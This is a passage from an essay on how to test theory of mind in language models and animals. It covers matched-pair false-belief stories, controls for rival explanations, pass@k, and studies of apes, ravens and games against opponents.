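| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
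| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

The two models with an effort setting, o3-mini and o1, are OpenAI reasoning models that reason for longer before answering when effort is set higher. With more effort, o3-mini became nearly perfect on false beliefs and much worse than guessing on true ones, while its average accuracy hardly changed. A system that always named the outdated place would produce a similar pattern. If the items came in matched pairs, o3-mini at high effort could have got both items right in at most 28.5% of the pairs. The larger o1 improved on true beliefs with more effort, but still got only about half of them right.

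Results on FANToM, a benchmark of conversations, fit the claim about robustness better. One of its scores gives credit for a conversation only if the model answers every question about it correctly. The reasoning model o1-preview did this for 44.4% of conversations and GPT-4o for 11.1%, though o3-mini never got above 1.9%.

Later studies have not settled the matter. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, at all three levels of reasoning effort, while people's estimates shifted towards the real location once they knew it. But the character was mistaken in every condition, so a model that always chose the outdated location would have given the same answers as GPT-5.

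*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests for the opposite mistake. In one story, Noor believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. She should change her mind if she tastes almond in the foam, but not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby, because the carton doesn't show what is in her cup. The benchmark has 2,415 such items, with clues for six senses. MiniMax-M2.5 was the best model at judging whether the belief should change, scoring 86%, and Kimi-K2-Thinking was the best at choosing the resulting belief, scoring 75%. Three graduate students averaged about 94% on both tasks.

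Models often changed the character's belief on weak evidence such as the carton. A model that does this would score well on a test made up only of changes that reverse the answer. Chan and colleagues also gave two models only the clue, without the story or the earlier belief. The models' scores fell, which suggests that the story mattered, but a separate check showed that some answers could still be guessed from the text of the clue alone.

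*Agentic Large Language Models* similarly describes frontier models in late 2026 as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but brittle to simple changes in format. However, GPT-5 and the other models with detailed results here are no longer the newest, and newer models may not fail on the same stories.

### More reliable, or newly able?

De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning models could already find the right answer to most of these stories before they were trained to reason, and that the training made them find it more reliably rather than giving them a new way of thinking about minds. They rely partly on Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that this kind of training helps a model reach correct answers more efficiently, but only on problems that its base model, the version before the training, could already solve some of the time.

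In one example, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then changed its answer to toys when the experimenters asked "Why?" It may have had the ability all along. But its second reply began "You're right to question this!", so it may have taken the question as a sign that the first answer was wrong. With only two plausible answers, a model that switches whenever it is questioned will correct every error. Asking "Why?" after correct answers too would show whether it abandons those just as readily.

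As a better test, de Haan and colleagues suggest comparing a reasoning model with its base model on pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, this probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The same formula applies to a researcher who tries several prompts.

Suppose a reasoning model solves a task 90% of the time and its base model solves it 20% of the time. The base model has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That would favour the explanation that the reasoning model is more reliable at something the base model can already do. If the base model never succeeded in hundreds of attempts at a task that the reasoning model usually solves, a new ability would be the better explanation. Claude with its reasoning off is not a base model, so it can't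 be used for this comparison, but DeepSeek-R1 and its base model are both available.

The measure needs some care with belief stories, because a guessing model soon hits on the right one of two answers. The remedy is to count an attempt as successful only if a whole set is right:

| Answers that must all be right | Guessing, 1 attempt | Guessing, 10 attempts | Guessing, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
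| 1 | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 32% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Given ten attempts at a single story, almost any base model would look capable, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that training had only made it more reliable. But a base model that passes one of Kosinski's sets of 16 even a few times in a hundred attempts is doing better than guessing.

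### How to write the changes

Start with a story that the model gets right in its ordinary form. Then write changes in pairs, one that reverses the answer and one that preserves it, and make the two as similar as possible. For the story in which Anne moves Sally's sandwich from the table to under the couch while Sally is out, the pairs might be:

| Reverses the answer (couch) | Preserves the answer (table) |
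|---|---|
| Anne texts Sally that the sandwich is under the couch | Anne texts Sally that the cat is under the couch |
| Anne texts Sally about the move, and Sally believes her | Anne texts Sally about the move, and Sally thinks she is joking |
| Through the window, Sally sees Anne move the sandwich | Through the window, a neighbour sees Anne move the sandwich |
| The question is where Anne will look | The question is where Sally will look |

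A model that always gives the usual answer is right on every story in the right-hand column and wrong on every story in the left. A model that switches its answer whenever the story contains something unusual does the reverse, at least in the first three rows. In those rows, neither model gets both stories in a pair right.

A new version of a story should differ from the original in only one way. Ullman's story in which Sam wrote the label herself differs in many small ways, so we can't tell which of them made a model fail. Even one added sentence can change which place the story mentions last or most often. Nickel and colleagues made the key words appear equally often in every version, and the order of the places should be controlled too.

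When a program assembles the test items, one kind of answer can become too common. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), the task was to act so that characters ended up with specified beliefs. A third of the basic goals involved no false belief, so three goals combined at random would all be free of false beliefs only once in 27 times. The researchers therefore reserved a quarter of the larger items for combinations with no false beliefs.

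Several people should answer the changed stories before any model does, because a change that seems trivial to its author may make the right answer unclear. In one of the new shoe-box stories, a friend has told Jake, a shoe enthusiast, that the box contains toys, and the question is whether it is true that Jake "is delighted to find it". DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length that Jake should not be delighted, but answered "true" after noting that the text describes him as delighted. The wording made the question ambiguous, and the model lost marks for a defensible reading.

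Researchers should keep some of the stories private. Ullman declined to publish a program for generating changes to the stories because developers could train a model on its output until it passed, without anyone learning what the model had understood. He added that his own paper had probably spoiled his examples for later researchers. A private set also helps to check for contamination, because a model that has memorised the public stories should do worse on the private ones.

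Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both the public and secret test sets of the SocialIQa benchmark. They drew 11 samples of 100 questions from each set and found no significant difference for either model, a result they call inconclusive. With GPT-4 scoring around 79%, a comparison of this size could easily miss an advantage of three or four percentage points on the public set. If the secret questions follow the same pattern as the public ones, a model that has learned the pattern will do equally well on both.

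For the same reason, a well-known change eventually needs its own control. Once transparent boxes are common in training data, a model may learn that a transparent box means the character knows the truth. The experimenter can then write a story in which the boxes are transparent but John comes home during a power cut and can't see into either box, so he will look for the cat where he left it.

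## Decide what a failure on a changed story shows

When a language model passes a familiar story but fails a changed version, researchers often conclude that it passed the familiar one by following a cue. They are assuming that anyone who reasons about beliefs would pass the changed version. Strachan and colleagues tested this assumption by giving people stories with Ullman's changes.

The researchers took three false-belief stories, about a cat, a carton of orange juice and some biscuits, and changed each in four ways. About 50 people answered each story, and nobody answered more than one. People did well when someone told the character about the move, and when the question was about the character who had moved the object. But when the containers were transparent, or the object was *on* them instead of *in* them, people tended to say that the character would look in the old place. GPT-3.5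 and GPT-4 failed on both of those changes, and when someone told the character about the move.

Failing two of the four changes can't show that a model lacks theory of mind, because people fail them too. The researchers point out that in those two, the character can learn the truth only after coming back, whereas a phone call changes his belief before he returns. The wording may also have misled people. Every story says that the character doesn't know what happened while he was away, and "Where will he look for the cat?" is an odd question about someone who can see the cat from the door.

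The newer reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested had trouble with the same two changes but did well on the phone call, so their results are closer to the human pattern than GPT-4's were in 2023. De Haan and colleagues didn't give their new stories to people, though, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

### What else can cause a failure

Psychologists distinguish competence, the ability itself, from performance, what a subject does in a particular test. The psychologist Chaz Firestone uses this distinction in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) to ask which machine failures reflect a real difference from people and which are superficial. Millière and Rathkopf make a similar point in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). A model can give wrong answers, as well as right ones, for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

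In one example from research on dogs, an experimenter hid a reward in a movable container, carried the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. According to Voudouris and colleagues, later research found that the container distracted the dogs, so they followed it instead of the reward. Other tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

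Voudouris and colleagues also give an example that weakens Ullman's comparison with a machine that fails on 213 × 261. Language models often fail on sums like 100100100 + 999999 because they receive numbers in irregular chunks of digits, and they do much better when researchers reduce this problem. A machine that fails on large numbers may have memorised a table, or it may be able to calculate but have trouble reading the numbers.

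With a changed belief story, there are at least four rival explanations to test:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result if the rival is right | Result if the model follows the familiar story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks some everyday knowledge, such as what people can see through glass | State it in the story | The answer becomes correct | The usual answer remains |
| The story has too many events or characters to track | Add the same material to a story whose usual answer is still right | Errors on both stories | Errors only where the usual answer is wrong |
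| The question has a second reasonable reading | Have people answer and explain, then reword it | People disagree, and rewording helps | People agree, and rewording doesn't help |
| The model favours the right answer but won't commit to it | Ask which answer is more likely | The right answer | The usual answer |

A very low score doesn't rule out the first explanation. GPT-4 scored 0% on Shapira and colleagues' stories about moved objects in transparent containers, but a model that reasoned perfectly about beliefs would also score 0% if it failed to infer that John could see into the box.

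To test the second explanation, the experimenter should compare changes that reverse the answer with changes that preserve it. Suppose extra characters make one model lose track in 40% of the stories, and it guesses between two places in those. It will get 80% right on both kinds of change. A second model gives the usual answer in 40% of the stories and reasons correctly in the rest. It will get 60% right where the answer reverses and 100% where it doesn't. If the two kinds of change are equally common, both models average 80%, so the average alone can't distinguish them.

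It also helps to look at which wrong answers a model gives. In one experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, the containers changed places as well as contents. In some conditions, one model gave a probability of 100% either to the right container or to the one now in its old position. It was apparently treating the character as someone who remembers a position instead of a container. An average score would have hidden this mistake about what people keep track of.

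### Spell out the missing step

Pi and colleagues developed a method called SCALPEL, which adds possible missing steps to a story one at a time. They started from 14 of the transparent-container stories that Shapira and colleagues had used. In one, Anna finds a transparent container that is full of ice cream but labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted with her find, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. The models answered each version of each story 20 times, so every percentage below comes from 280 answers:

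| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

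Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so the word was probably not GPT-4's problem. Adding that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, and adding that she recognised the contents helped far more. If GPT-4 had repeated the label in every story of this kind, the last addition shouldn't have helped.

However, the added sentence might be a cue. It puts more text between the label and the question, mentions a mental state and draws attention to the contents. Pi and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4 on two more versions. When Anna "recognizes what it says", meaning the label, the model got 27% right. When she "visualizes what is inside", it got 56% right. The second version mentions a mental state and the contents, but doesn't say that Anna knows what they are.

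Log-odds show how much each part of the sentence contributed:

| Version | Log-odds of a correct answer | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container | −1.36 | – |
| Anna also looks at it | −0.39 | 0.97 |
| She also visualises what is inside | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| She recognises it instead of visualising it | 2.16 | 1.93 |

Replacing "visualizes" with "recognizes" accounted for 55% of the total increase of 3.52. The rest came from wording that doesn't specify whether Anna knows what is in the container.

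Another control would be a story that contains the same words but still has the label as the right answer. For example, the container could be opaque, and Anna's brother could open it, recognise what is inside and close it again before she arrives. If GPT-4 answered "ice cream", the words would be working as a cue.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, but was less robust than people. They add that theory of mind arguably includes knowing that someone who looks into a clear container will recognise its contents. If so, the study found a gap in theory of mind, though much smaller than the original score of 20% suggested. The explanation fits GPT-3.5 less well, since that model was barely above chance even with the whole step spelled out.

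### Caution and bias in the faux pas test

GPT-4's low score on the stories about social blunders, such as Lisa's remark about Jill's curtains, had a different cause. GPT-4 tended not to commit to an answer, which became clear when Strachan and colleagues asked it which answer was more likely. More generous scoring would not have revealed this, because the scores hardly rose when they gave credit to replies that only mentioned the right answer as a possibility.

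The reworded question shared a weakness with the original, because the right answer was still the same in every story. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories in three versions each. In one story, Jeremy parks his new bright green sports car in front of his office, and his colleague Sophie arrives. She says one of three things:

- The ugliest car she has ever seen is parked out front, which suggests that she doesn't know it is Jeremy's.
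- Her alarm clock broke this morning, which suggests nothing either way.
- She would love to go for a ride after work, which suggests that she knows.

The researchers asked whether it was more likely that Sophie knew or didn't know, and also whether anyone had said something they should not have said. They gave the stories to 900 people, and each model gave 90 answers per version:

| | Suggests she doesn't know | Suggests nothing | Suggests she knows |
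|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsure whether she knew** | | | |
| People | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 47% | 19% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Said that someone had made an improper remark** | | | |
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Compared with the neutral version, GPT-4 said "didn't know" more often after the insult and "knew" more often after the request for a ride. This is evidence that it was using the story, and that its original failure came mostly from caution. LLaMA2-70B answered much the same whether Sophie's remark suggested that she knew or suggested nothing. It also found an improper remark in every story, including the one about the alarm clock. Its perfect score on the original test therefore came at least partly from a bias.

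Some doubt remains about how GPT-4 reached its answers. When it added an explanation, the most common kind was circular, such as that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she had spoken without realising they were new. When the remark suggested that the speaker knew, 17 of GPT-4's 90 answers were unsure, compared with none from the 298 people who read that version.

The faux pas test also had questions with more than one reasonable reading. In one story, Emma has not yet heard that Alice won a competition they both entered. Alice says that she is sorry about Emma's story, Emma asks what she means, and Alice replies "Oh nothing". The test question is whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard. She hadn't when she first spoke, but she probably had by the end. Both people and models sometimes answered that she had, so the researchers accepted that answer.

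Another question, whether anyone had said something they should not have said, caused trouble only for people. A sizeable minority answered no, because the speaker hadn't known any better and so had done nothing wrong. When the researchers counted a story as correct only if all four answers about it were right, people's scores fell and the models' hardly changed. Many of the people who answered no could say which remark was hurtful, but someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that they hadn't noticed the blunder.

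### The same answers or the same computation

What a failure shows also depends on which claim the experimenter was testing. One claim is that a model gives the same answers as people, and another is that it uses the same computation. Hu and colleagues describe a third, stronger claim, that this computation uses a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and works backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires behind it.

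Most of the favourable evidence concerns the answers a model gives, while most researchers who change the stories want to know how the model computes those answers. A high score on ordinary stories and a low score on changed ones can therefore both be accurate.

Hu and colleagues think tests should target how a model computes its answers. They too use the example of a program that looks up products in a multiplication table. If someone adds the right answer to the table after every mistake, the program's score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. A company that keeps updating its model on the stories it fails could create the same illusion of progress, so they recommend testing open models that nobody is updating. They acknowledge that people sometimes rely on a memorized table too, as most of us do for 7 × 8, so the way people reach an answer does not always provide a single standard.

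A test of the computation usually needs more complicated stories, which also make demands unrelated to belief. Developmental psychologists have argued for decades about the age at which children acquire theory of mind, partly because some young children fail the usual tests but succeed on simpler ones. Hu and two colleagues, including Ullman, who introduced the changes, advise researchers to list the extra demands of each test, add a control for each, and measure how people do instead of assuming that they will be perfect.

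They also give an example of wording that works against the right answer. In Shapira and colleagues' story about the mislabelled hard drive, the boss tells the engineer that it contains audio, so she should expect audio. But the story introduces the label with "Yet, confusingly", which could lead a reader to expect someone to be confused. A model that answers "video" may be responding to this hint about the writer's intentions.

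The reason for a failure matters less when the aim is to decide whether a product is safe. Hu and colleagues accept that the strictest test may be appropriate for a model whose users could be harmed emotionally or physically. A model that misjudges what a distressed person believes is a problem whether a cue, a long conversation or excessive caution caused the error.

### Fair comparison and the sceptic's reply

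In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this can happen in tests of grammar, where researchers may dismiss a person's mistakes as slips but expect a model to be nearly perfect. The remedy is to give people and models the same items under matched conditions.

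People and models also have to be scored the same way. In the study by Trott and colleagues, people answered about 82.7% of ordinary belief passages correctly. If their errors were independent, they would get both passages of a pair right 68% of the time (0.827²) and all of a set of eight right only 22% of the time (0.827⁸). Real errors cluster, because some participants don't pay attention, so the true figure for sets of eight is probably higher. But a researcher who requires a model to get whole sets right and assumes that people would score 100% is likely to exaggerate the difference between them.

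Sceptics reply that a general ability to reason about beliefs should survive such small changes, and Ullman argued that his changes rely on common-sense principles that children already have. Sceptics also reply that a model has still failed a story even if people make errors too. People did badly on some of the changed stories, but Hu and colleagues note that models did significantly worse.

A model's success on the original stories would need explaining even if nobody had changed them. The model may have worked out its answers from similar questions in its training data, without having seen the exact ones. Subbarao Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval", and Melanie Mitchell describes it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. An experimenter who throws out every changed story that people find difficult still hasn't tested this explanation.

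I think both sides are right about something here, but an excuse for a failure should count only if it predicts a further result.

If a model failed because the changed story was too demanding, it should also make errors on changes that don't alter the correct answer. If it failed because it was being cautious, it should answer correctly when asked which answer is more likely. If the model doesn't behave as an explanation predicts, that explanation is wrong.

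The two positions also imply different standards of proof. Someone who insists on fair comparison should accept that a model lacks the ability if people pass the changed story and the model still fails after the experimenter states the missing facts, simplifies the story and asks for the likelier answer. A sceptic should accept that a model has more than a memorised script if it passes new, unpublished changed stories without that help, and also gets the matching stories right when the change leaves the answer the same.

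### From results to conclusions

The table assumes that the model passed the original story. The rows after the first apply only if people pass the changed version.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| People fail the changed story too | The story can't show that the model lacks an ability people have; rewrite it |
| The model gives the usual answer whether or not the change reverses it, even after the checks for rival explanations | It was relying on the familiar story, at least for items of this kind |
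| It succeeds once the story states a missing step, and the same words don't mislead it elsewhere | It can use the step but doesn't reliably supply it |
| It makes errors equally often on changes that reverse the answer and changes that preserve it | The extra demands are a likely cause; simplify the story and test again |
| It won't commit, but picks the right answer as likelier, and its choice reverses when the story does | The failure was caution |
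| Its answer stays the same when the story points the other way | Its success on the original may have come from a bias |
| It passes both kinds of change without help | The cues that these changes tested don't explain its success; others might |

The first row doesn't apply to GPT-4's failure on the phone-call stories, since people passed them. The failure doesn't yet meet the conditions of the second row either, because those stories also say that the character "doesn't know what happened" while he was away. That sentence evidently didn't mislead people, but it may have misled GPT-4. An experimenter could delete it and run the stories again. If GPT-4 still named the old place, that would strengthen the case that it was relying on the familiar story. If it named the new place, the deleted sentence would be the likelier cause of the failure.

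## Use tests that past experience could not have taught

Even when a test contains no cues to the answer, an animal may pass because it has learned how others behave. Scrub jays, for example, often move their hidden food if another bird watched them hide it. *After 150 years of watching* (2022) describes a dispute about why. Nicola Clayton and colleagues assume the jays take the other bird's perspective, while Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli claim the jays have learned to move food whenever another bird has watched them.

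The second explanation is behaviour reading, in which the animal connects something it can observe, such as a face turned towards the food, with what usually follows, such as theft. Blinding can't rule this out, because nobody is cueing the animal. A true-belief control can't either, because the rule "others search in the last place where they were facing the object" gives the right answer whether Sally leaves the room or watches Anne move the sandwich.

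Rewards during an experiment can also teach such rules. In 1979, Guy Woodruff and David Premack reported that chimpanzees pointed a competitive trainer to an empty container and a cooperative one to the container with food. One trainer wore white and the other green, so the chimpanzees may have learned which container to point at for each colour, without intending to deceive anyone.

### The goggles test

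Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed a test in which the animal has to rely on its own experience of seeing:

1. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. It can see through only one pair. For half the animals this is the red pair, and for the other half the blue. No chimpanzee ever sees anyone else wearing goggles.
2. In training, someone hides food in one of four containers while one trainer watches and another is out of the room. Both trainers then point to a container, and the chimpanzee gets a reward for choosing the one indicated by the trainer who stayed.
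3. In occasional novel tests, both trainers stay in the room, one wearing red goggles and the other blue. The chimpanzee should now follow the trainer whose goggles it was able to see through.

The chimpanzee could not have learned the right response by watching others. Both trainers face the food, so the chimpanzee can't use a rule about faces or posture to choose between them. They differ only in the colour of their goggles' rims, and the chimpanzee has never seen what someone in red or blue goggles does next. If every chimpanzee preferred red, half of them would always be right and the other half always wrong, so the average score would be 50%.

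Heyes also proposed rewarding the chimpanzee for every choice or for none, to prevent learning during the novel tests. To check the goggles, she suggested trying to train other chimpanzees to distinguish a trainer in opaque goggles from one in see-through goggles with the same colour of rim. If the animals could learn this, the goggles would differ in some visible way and the test would contain a cue.

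### Where apes expect a mistaken person to look

The best-known evidence that apes anticipate false beliefs comes from a different kind of test. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans short films while an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked. In one film, a man watches an apelike character, King Kong, hide in one of two haystacks. In the other, King Kong hides a stolen stone in one of two boxes. The man misses King Kong's escape, or the removal of the stone, then comes back to search, approaching between the two hiding places without indicating which one he will choose.

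| Film | Apes tested | Looked at either place | Looked first where the man believed the target was | Probability of so uneven a split by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 40 | 30 | 20 (67%) | 9.8% |
| Boxes | 30 | 22 | 17 (77%) | 1.6% |

The combined result for the 29 apes that took part in both experiments was stronger, with a probability of about 0.1% under chance. Each film had two versions. In one, the man saw the target move from the first hiding place to the second before he left, so he should search the second. In the other, it moved while he was away, so he should search the first. An ape that always looked at the first place, or always at the second, would have been right in only one version.

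Heyes objected that attention and memory might explain the result without any understanding of minds. The man's position relative to the boxes before he disappeared could have primed the apes to look at one of them when he reappeared. A moving coloured shape might have the same effect, so she suggested repeating the test with inanimate objects. The original team did this in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017). The apes watched the key events but made far fewer anticipatory looks, with no significant tendency towards the correct place. This counts against Heyes's explanation, but having fewer looks to analyse made the control less likely to detect an effect of priming.

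Krupenye and colleagues chose unusual scenes so that the apes could not have learned what happens in them, but this control does not address behaviour reading. They acknowledge that a general rule that people search for things where they last saw them would still work. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) provides further evidence from a task in which apes could help a person, but a rule of this kind could apply there too.

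### Barriers that look alike

Earlier versions of the goggles test gave mixed results. Chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from a person in a see-through mask over one in an opaque mask. But when they competed for food, they tried to steal from behind a screen they had found to be opaque, rather than from behind an identical-looking one they had seen through. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) combined the goggles test with the film about the boxes.

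Forty-seven apes first saw a barrier covered in white cloth. For 23 of them the cloth was opaque, and for the other 24 it was a mesh they could see through up close. The two barriers looked the same from a distance. An experimenter spent about five minutes moving food and objects behind the barrier, and gave each ape a short reminder on the day of the test.

All the apes then watched the same film. A man sees Kong put an object in a box, then hides behind the barrier. Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it away. When the man returns, he reaches between the boxes for six seconds. If the barrier is opaque, he should still believe the object is in the first box. If it is see-through, he knows the object is gone, and the ape has no reason to expect him to search either box.

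The researchers scored how long each ape looked at the boxes:

score = (time on first box − time on second box) / (time on both boxes)

An ape that looks at the first box for three seconds and the second for one scores (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. Only 30 apes looked at either box. The 13 in the opaque group favoured the first box (p = 0.019), while the 17 in the see-through group showed no preference. The two groups differed significantly (p = 0.033).

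Where the apes looked first did not differ between the groups (p = 0.46), although first looks had been the main measure in 2016. Kano and colleagues note that looking time has given more consistent results in human studies too. But accepting a result on either of two measures makes a false positive more likely, just as trying several prompts does. The study also tested only 30 apes, so the finding needs replication.

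### What critics still dispute

Since both groups watched the same film, a rule based only on the man's behaviour can't explain why they looked at the boxes differently. But critics can extend the rule. The apes might have learned from their own experience whether the barrier blocks a straight line between eyes and objects, then applied a rule they already had about how others behave when that line is blocked. They could do this without attributing an experience of seeing to the man.

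Kano and colleagues accept that their study can't rule this out. They cite as evidence against it an experiment in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors, because a person can see something in a mirror without facing it directly.

Researchers also dispute what the apes attribute, if they attribute anything. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill propose a minimal system that records where someone last encountered an object. Such a system could predict where the man will search, but it could not represent a false belief about what an object *is*. To test for that, researchers would need a story about mistaken identity, not just a change of place.

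The method is also in doubt, because attempts to repeat the original looking test with people have often failed in the version where the object moves while the agent is away. Kano and colleagues chose that version as the more demanding one, and their apes passed, but nobody has established why people often do not.

### Ravens and a peephole

Ravens finish hiding food sooner, and return less often to improve the hiding place, when another raven is watching. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) used these habits to test whether ravens consider what an unseen bird can see. The experiment used two adjacent rooms, and each window between them had a cover with a small peephole.

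Each raven first learned to look through a peephole and find cheese that a person had hidden in the next room. Later it hid food of its own under three conditions:

| Window | Peephole | Next room | What the ravens did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | closed | live ravens | hid food quickly, improved it less |
| Covered | closed | live ravens, audible but out of sight | took longer, improved it more |
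| Covered | open | recorded raven sounds, no bird | hid food quickly, improved it less |

With the peephole open, the nine ravens finished hiding food sooner than when both window and peephole were closed (p = 0.012) and returned less often to improve their hiding places (p = 0.024). No other raven was present whose gaze they could follow, and they had never watched another raven use a peephole. *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (2012) had used a computer model to suggest that stress could make birds move their food. Bugnyar and colleagues reject stress as an explanation for their results because stressed birds should have returned more often.

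The researchers never played the recordings with the peephole closed, so the second and third conditions differ in two ways. They argue that a strange recording should have made the ravens cautious in general, but the birds still went back to look at their food and only touched it less. The ravens may instead have learned to associate an open peephole with company, since each had met a person on the other side of one during training.

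The ravens also failed a more detailed test of perspective. They could have hidden food to the side of the open peephole, where nobody looking through it could see. They made an average of 2.78 hiding places out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Bugnyar and colleagues base their conclusion on the psychologist Andrew Whiten's criterion that an animal represents a mental state if it treats many different situations as signs of the same thing and uses that to guide many different actions. By this standard, an open window and an open peephole should both lead a raven to hurry and to leave its food alone. The more of these combinations a raven showed, the less plausible it would be that it had learned a separate rule for each.

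### What could be untaught for a language model

An experimenter can control whether a chimpanzee has ever seen anyone in goggles, but a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of blindfolds, one-way mirrors and the goggles test itself, as well as the published false-belief stories. Critics have to suppose that apes somehow learned a rule such as "people search where they last saw things", whereas a model could have learned it from text that states it directly.

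A particular fact can still be new if a program draws it at random after the model's training. A text version of the goggles test could work like this. The model explores a room by typing commands and finds that it can see through screens of one colour but not the other. It then reads:

> Sally puts her sandwich on the table and stands behind the blue screen, facing the table. Anne moves the sandwich under the couch. Sally comes back. Where will Sally look for her sandwich?

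| What the model found | Sally stands behind | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue is see-through, red is opaque | blue | couch |
| Blue is see-through, red is opaque | red | table |
| Red is see-through, blue is opaque | blue | table |
| Red is see-through, blue is opaque | red | couch |

As with other matched pairs, a model that ignores what it found gets exactly half of these right. It could not have learned from its training data which colour was see-through in this run. But a model that passed might only be combining the new fact with a familiar rule about people whose view is blocked, so the critics' objection to the ape study applies more strongly here.

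### Games against opponents of different depth

In a game, the right move can depend on what an opponent is about to do, so a player can't just repeat a published answer. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 2,099 model agents (separate runs of four models) and 251 people play two such games against computer programs.

In the inspection game, the player acts as an employee and chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does well by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. The program playing the employer tracked the employee's habits and also took into account what the employee might expect. Each game lasted 150 rounds.

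Some agents received a standard prompt, and others had to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. The study's formulas imply that a successful round paid 50 and an unsuccessful one nothing, so tossing a coin would earn 25 per round on average against any opponent. These were the actual earnings:

| Player | Standard prompt | Predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
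| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| People | about 27 | not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as people without the extra instruction. It beat the coin by a small margin, but over 15,000 rounds that margin is far too large to be luck.

The instruction to predict the employer's move first helped every model that received it, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek shirked in nearly 99% of rounds, and the employer took advantage. With the new prompt, it varied its moves and did as well as it would have by flipping a coin. Gemini earned much more than before, even though its predictions were right less often than chance.

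Sohail and colleagues also fitted formulas for different strategies to the players' choices. After the new prompt, Gemini's choices best matched a strategy based on what the opponent expects. Gemini may have been reasoning incorrectly about the employer, but its higher earnings are no evidence that it understood the employer.

### Is the instruction to predict a cue?

The instruction doesn't reveal the right move, so a model can't succeed merely by obeying it. But it tells the model to consider the opponent's next move, and the experiment is partly meant to find out whether a model does this unprompted. GPT-4.1's improvement shows that it can use a prediction of that move when asked to make one, but its score with the standard prompt gives no evidence that it makes one otherwise.

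Two more prompts would help explain the improvement. One could ask the model to write down its own move from two rounds earlier, which adds a step without mentioning the opponent's plans. The other could tell it to avoid being predictable. If either raised earnings as much as the original instruction, the model would not need to predict its opponent to achieve the improvement.

GPT-5 never received the instruction, so this problem doesn't affect its results.

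### Rock-paper-scissors without the words

The second game was rock-paper-scissors. Language models favour some of the usual names for the moves, so Sohail and colleagues renamed them J, Q and Z for the models. They did not rename "work", "shirk" or "inspect" in the other game.

The programs played at three levels. The level-0 program relied on simple habits. Level 1 expected a level-0 player and chose a move to beat it, and level 2 expected a level-1 player. The best response is to reason one level deeper than the opponent. A win earned one point and a loss cost one, and this is how the average score per round changed with each extra level:

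| Player | Change in score per level |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.057 |
| People | −0.032 |
| DeepSeek, predict first | −0.116 |
| DeepSeek, standard prompt | −0.233 |

GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level and was the only player to do better against deeper opponents. According to a formula fitted to its choices, it usually reasoned one level above each opponent, while people clearly did so only against the simplest one. That analysis left out the 45% of rounds to which the formula could not assign a dominant belief about the opponent. Predicting first did not significantly change DeepSeek's overall score, but it reduced the decline against deeper opponents.

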